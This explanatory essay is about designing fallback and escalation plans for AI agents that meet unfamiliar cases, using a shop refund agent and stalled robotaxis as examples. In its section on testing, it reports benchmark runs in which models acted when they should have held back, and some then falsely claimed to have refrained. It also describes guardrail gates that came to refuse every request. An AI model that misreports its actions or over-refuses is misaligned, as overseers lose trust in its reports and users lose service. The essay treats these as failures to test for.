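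The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car deserves its classification as highly automated if, while waiting for help, it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. A car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs one level lower. His point applies to the shop too. An agent that has promised an answer by tomorrow depends on a person to keep that promise, so its designers shouldn't describe it as handling the case.

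Smith also speculates about other ways that help might have failed. A power failure could have taken down the mobile network, leaving the cars with no help. Remote workers might have recommended actions that the cars' software rejected. Poor handling of the queue might have added to the delays caused by the shortage of workers. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers answering requests in order of arrival could have advised a car that couldn't move until the one in front got its answer.

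The order in which staff answer queries matters for emails too. A customer with a dangerous heater shouldn't wait behind twenty customers whose unusual spelling set off false alarms. The agent could attach its reason for each query so that staff can answer possible hazards first. But if the agent ranks the queries itself, it needs some idea of which are urgent, and that judgement is also uncertain in an unseen state.

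If the company's helpers don't respond, others may have to help instead. At the hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's emergency department, said city responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which could delay help for people in life-threatening danger. Waymo's representative accepted full responsibility for the gaps in communication and said the company had kept the service running at first so passengers could finish their trips.

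### When the helper is equally unprepared

The guarantees compare the agent with the demonstrator or mentor, so if staff have never handled a recall either, the agent can satisfy every theorem and still give bad advice. A new employee might apply the returns policy and refuse the heater refund because the purchase is fourteen months old. Plaut and colleagues' agent would store the refusal and could repeat it to the next 59 customers without asking again.

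The pessimistic imitator would also learn too much from the mistake. Suppose two models have equal weight, and one gives refusal a probability of 99% in recalls while the other gives it 1%. After a single refusal, the first model has 99% of their combined weight. The agent correctly treats the answer as evidence of what staff do, but the designers want to know what staff would do after thinking about it or talking to the manufacturer.

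Designers can reduce this risk by letting a helper who doesn't know the answer pass the case to a manager, and by having the agent wait for a second person to approve an answer before reusing it. Both steps make help slower, so they are most worthwhile for questions whose answers the agent will repeat many times.

A helper who knows enough to answer may also lack information about the case. A remote worker sees a junction only through the car's cameras, and a member of staff may see only the agent's summary of an email. If the summary reads "heater, bought fourteen months ago, customer wants refund", an experienced employee will probably refuse. The agent has asked the right person at the right time but got the wrong answer, because it left out the recall. Sending the original message along with the summary adds a minute of reading for staff, but avoids relying on the agent to recognise what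 matters in a case it has just flagged as unfamiliar.

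## Choosing a fallback and testing it

An agent in an unseen state can act by analogy, return to a familiar state, stop, or ask for help. Its designers need a rule for which to try first.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chow published a rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate it, the classifier should decline whenever the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the cost of declining. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop $400 and an answer from staff costs $4. If the agent's chance of error is p, it should ask whenever

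p × $400 > $4, which means p > 1%

If a mistake costs only $40, the threshold rises to 10%.

Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule has the same form when designers fix the share of requests to pass to staff instead of the price of an answer. The agent ranks requests by expected loss and passes on those with the highest. Staff with time for only a few requests should therefore see a 2% chance of a $400 mistake (an expected loss of $8) before a 15% chance of a $40 mistake ($6), even though the agent is less sure about the second request.

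*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimated chances of error are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The shop could set a lower threshold for electrical goods if the agent tends to be overconfident about them.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Chow's rule compares only acting and asking, but designers can score any fallback in a similar way:

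expected cost = chance of error × harm + cost of delay + cost of help

| Fallback | When an error is unlikely | Can the shop undo a mistake? | Delay | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act by analogy | The nearest demonstrations agree and share whatever matters | Only if the action is reversible | None | No |
| Return to a familiar state | A way back exists and leads somewhere safe | Usually | Short | No |
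| Stop, or send a holding reply | Nothing gets worse during the wait | Yes, until the delay does harm | Until someone decides | Later |
| Ask | The helper knows the answer and sees the whole case | Depends on the answer | As long as the queue | Now |

The agent should act on the cracked mug reported in Portuguese, because a 0.5% chance of a $400 mistake has an expected cost of only $2. For the unopened item returned on day 31, a 50% chance of a $40 mistake has an expected cost of $20, so it should ask. The recalled heater is harder because nobody can reliably estimate either the chance of error or the harm.

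Reversibility also affects the order of steps. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them. Looking up an order changes nothing, and the agent can fully undo a hold on an order by lifting it. If the agent pays the wrong customer, the shop can only try to make up for the mistake, perhaps by asking for the money back. If it tells someone that a dangerous heater is safe, the harm may be impossible to repair. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step limits every later correction, so the agent should leave such steps until last.

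An agent can also do useful work while it waits for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can search records for the missing fact, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or submit a question, which it withdraws if a search succeeds first. Suppose the product records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. After two failures, asking is probably better.

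Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, since the person can answer while it works. Their policy for coordinating agents had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The policy assumes that every answer is correct and that the chances of finding an answer are known.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller to compare such options for agents that use software tools. It scores each option as

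chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of an unauthorised irreversible action

They copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted option at each one, and let the agent finish the task. The controller raised the average score on unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.02 to 0.06 across three sizes of agent, though two of the three gains could be due to chance. Critical errors became more common in every evaluation that reported them. In one set-up, λ and η were both 1, so an unauthorised irreversible action counted no more than a failed task. The shop should give such actions much more weight.

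### Where expected cost stops being enough

The average risk per decision can fall while the total risk of irreparable harm grows. Suppose an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe at its t-th decision is 1/(t + 1). The average risk per decision falls towards zero, but the chance of getting through T decisions without a catastrophe is only 1/(T + 1). Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of averaging them, and require the agent's total extra risk over the mentor's to approach zero.

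The chance of error may also be impossible to estimate. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, the shop would need 299 checked replies to similar requests without a mistake, and it has no checked replies about recalls. The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. In tests on satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions helped less as conditions moved further from those in training. The benefit eventually fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports similar overconfidence on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data.

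The argument for a *worst-case rule* is strongest here. Under this rule, the agent picks the option whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. If it refuses the heater refund, or pays it without comment, the customer may keep using the heater and have a fire. If it tells her to unplug the heater and wait, the likely worst outcome is a day's delay and some staff time. The agent can therefore choose the warning without knowing the probability of a fire.

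The usual objection to a strict worst-case rule is that it can forbid everything. A frail customer could also come to harm if she unplugs her only heater in January, or if she gets no answer. Statistical safeguards can end up refusing everything too. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a gate that answers a request only when it seems reliable enough. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the accuracy of an outdated gate's answers fell to 75%. Correcting exactly for the new mix raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the gate then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers had changed enough, the recalibrated gate answered nothing.

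A workable compromise is to apply worst-case reasoning only to a written list of irreparable harms, such as fire and injury. Designers discard an option if another prevents all the same listed harms and at least one more. They then choose among the remaining options by expected loss. This method always leaves at least one option, but the list may omit the harm that matters. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a similar legal limit on what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect, with exceptions where delay would be dangerous.

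### An ordered plan for the refund agent

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) arranges a robot's fallbacks in a ladder. The robot brakes, then reverses to its last position with a permitted action, then plans again, and finally calls a person. Braking comes first because engineers have checked in advance that it is safe throughout the robot's operating range. The shop can't say the same of silence, so its plan needs a different start:

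1. Complete or cancel any half-finished transaction, and take no new step that the shop can't undo.
2. If the message mentions a possible danger, send the safety reply that staff wrote in advance.
3. Look for a rule that staff have already approved for this kind of request, and search the product records at most twice.
4. Ask staff, attaching the original message and the reason for the alarm. Possible dangers go to the front of the queue.
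5. If nobody answers within a day, or within two hours for a possible danger, ask the duty manager.
6. If the manager doesn't answer either, apply a default that staff chose beforehand, and keep the case open.

By default, the agent could respond to the heater case by repeating the warning, giving the manufacturer's recall number and refunding the $30. For harmless requests worth up to $40, it could give a full refund. For anything else, it could explain that the shop hasn't decided yet and give a phone number.

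Gao and colleagues advise that a fallback shouldn't rely on the component that failed. A simple program with a list of danger words should therefore send the safety reply, so that the reply still goes out if the language model is unavailable. They also note that a robot needs a safe way to wait if handing over to a person takes longer than its remaining safety margin. The safety reply serves the same purpose for the shop.

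*AutoSwarm* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating groups of agents, has a useful rule that a missing answer never counts as approval. When the waiting time runs out, the question stays open and can go to a supervisor. The system also checks beforehand that the helper can reply without waiting for the agent to finish, since otherwise each could wait for the other indefinitely.

### A surge after a recall

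Now suppose a recall raises the share of unseen requests to 20%, or 100 of the day's 500. With the detector from the earlier example, which catches 95% of unseen requests and flags 5% of ordinary ones, the shop gets

100 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.05 = 115 alarms a day

instead of the usual 30 or so. Staff can answer 40. The backlog grows by 75 a day and reaches 375 after five days. Even if alarms then return to 30 a day, staff have only ten spare answers daily, so clearing the backlog takes more than five weeks.

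A monthly budget would hide the problem. A month with 29 ordinary days and one surge day has 985 alarms, well within a capacity of 1,200, but 75 customers get no answer on the surge day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore sets human capacity for each day or batch.

One response is to raise the threshold for asking as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is optimal when the agent's accuracy at each confidence level is known. If 80 requests are waiting, a new one waits two days. At $5 a day, the delay adds $10 to the $4 cost of an answer, so the chance of error that justifies asking about a possible $400 mistake rises from 1% to 3.5%. Raising the threshold suits ordinary requests, but the agent has no reliable estimate of its chance of error with the heater, so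 possible dangers should go to staff however long the queue is.

Grouping the alarms is more effective. Suppose 94 of the 100 unseen requests concern the heater, and one in ten of those needs an individual answer, perhaps because someone was hurt.

| Alarms | Number a day | Before staff approve a recall rule | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, ordinary | 80 | Safety reply at once, refund waits | Agent applies the rule |
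| Heater, needs an individual answer | 9 | Staff answer first | Staff answer first |
| Everything else | 26 | Staff answer | Staff answer |

Staff then have 35 requests a day, which leaves five answers for spot checks. Until they approve the rule, the agent must stop refusing or closing any case that mentions the heater. About 20 of the 26 other alarms are false, but the agent can't tell which, so staff have to read them all.

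Grouping fails if the unseen requests have nothing in common, for instance because the shop has just opened in a new country. Staff would then answer the 40 requests with the highest expected loss, and the other 75 would wait or get the default. Default refunds of up to $40 could cost $3,000 a day, whereas having people answer those 75 requests would cost $300, so the shop should try to find temporary staff first.

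If the detector flags emails about the recalled heater no more often than ordinary ones, the day's total stays at about 30 alarms while the agent mishandles roughly 90 requests. A surge alert like Waymo's, triggered by a sudden increase in messages about one product, could catch this.

### Testing the whole arrangement

Holding out random requests makes the test too easy, because the log will usually contain similar ones. The designers should remove whole types of request, such as every complaint about electrical faults, retrain the agent and detector, and test them on the removed requests. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, the controller handed back control after making the same choice several times in a row. With a limit of four, it raised scores by 0.035 on held-out tasks from the families used in development, but by only 0.004 on new families.

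The tests also need pairs of nearly identical cases, one where the agent should act and one where it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 such pairs, so an agent that always acted or always refused wouldn't get both cases right in any pair. The 17 models tested acted correctly 80.6% of the time when they should have acted, but held back correctly only 59.1% of the time when they shouldn't have. The best model got both cases right in 59.5% of pairs. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the design is still useful. The shop could send the same heater email with and without the recall notice.

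In the runs where the models should have held back, they failed in different ways. They went ahead in 19.7% of these runs. In 17.8% they took no harmful step but stopped without explaining why, and in 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have refrained. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A test that checks only the agent's final message would miss such cases, so designers also need to check the log of its actions.

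Tests should introduce disturbances in the middle of a task as well as at the start. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), researchers pushed a walking robot and let a monitor switch it to a balancing policy. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. Under the hardest pushes, it gave an average of 0.58 seconds' warning before the robot's torso hit the ground. Results can vary with the kind of disturbance. In the RoboRecover benchmark, Li and colleagues found that when one policy was approaching an object, it recovered in 77% of attempts after the task had slipped back a stage but in only 50% after the scene had changed. The shop could make the payment system fail just after the agent cancels an order, or have the customer mention an injury in her second message.

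*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use help by removing essential facts from programming and database tasks. It compares agents that have all the facts, agents that can ask for them, and agents with no helper. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time with all the facts but only 39.3% when it had to ask. It asked about 61% of the missing facts, and 54% of its questions were relevant. When it could read only the task description, without exploring the database, it found 11% of the missing facts, so a check made before the agent starts work would miss many of them.

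The version without a helper confirmed that the tasks required help, but it didn't test what a good agent does when help fails. To test that, the shop should run its plan in separate runs with staff who answer promptly, two days late, wrongly, or not at all. In every run, the safety reply should still go out and unanswered questions should stay open.

A single success rate hides the difference between an agent that stops too often and one that does harm. Designers should report missed alarms, needless stops and harm separately, and distinguish tasks the agent completed alone from those it completed with help. *RoboMonitor* (2026) gives most of these figures for a real packing robot. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of them and completed 35 of 40 trials. No false alarm triggered a recovery, but 40 trials are too few to rule out that this happens in 7% of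 trials.

Accurate alarms can still be worse than none. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) judged robot alarms by what happened after someone acted on them. They restored a simulator to saved moments and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all. Of 66 failed runs in one setting, 14 had a moment from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded, and allowing a scripted recovery as well raised that to 34. When the response was to stop and start again, the break-even point was

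false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure)/(cost of a false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail. Even a perfect detector could afford false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One monitor, tuned to a nominal rate of 5%, cost more than never intervening.

The shop can make the same calculation. On an ordinary day, 30 alarms at $4 each cost about $120, and fewer than six are real. The arrangement pays for itself if each real alarm prevents more than about $21 of harm on average.

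### What to log and when to learn from it

For every alarm, the shop should record the original message, the detector's score, the action the agent would have taken, the fallback it used, who answered, how long the answer took and what happened afterwards. Without a record of the agent's intended action, nobody can tell later whether the alarm prevented a mistake.

The log will be biased, because staff check only the requests that the agent passes on. Saketos and colleagues warn that a few lucky early results can make an agent look reliable on some kind of request. The agent then stops passing on those requests, so it gets no new answers that could correct the impression. Their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until it has enough answers. Answers also arrive late when the queue is long, so the agent learns most slowly during a surge, when it most needs to learn.

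Random checks reduce the bias. If staff review a random 1% of the requests that raised no alarm, they see about five a day and collect 299 in roughly two months. If they find no errors in the 299, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on such requests was below 1% during that period. The result doesn't apply to kinds of requests that didn't arise.

A new answer should join the demonstrations only after a second person has approved it and complaints have had time to appear. Holding replies and defaults should stay out, or the agent will learn that the right response to a recall is to delay. The agent's own decisions under the recall rule should stay out too. Five days of the surge would bring 470 heater emails, or 4.5% of the enlarged log, although staff had made only one main decision. It is better to store that decision once, as a rule with an expiry date, and add the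 individual answers as separate demonstrations.

The designers should also keep some new answers out of training and use them only to reset the detector's threshold and repeat the tests. Priye and colleagues point out that a guarantee about a gate's accuracy requires a fresh sample that wasn't used to design the gate.
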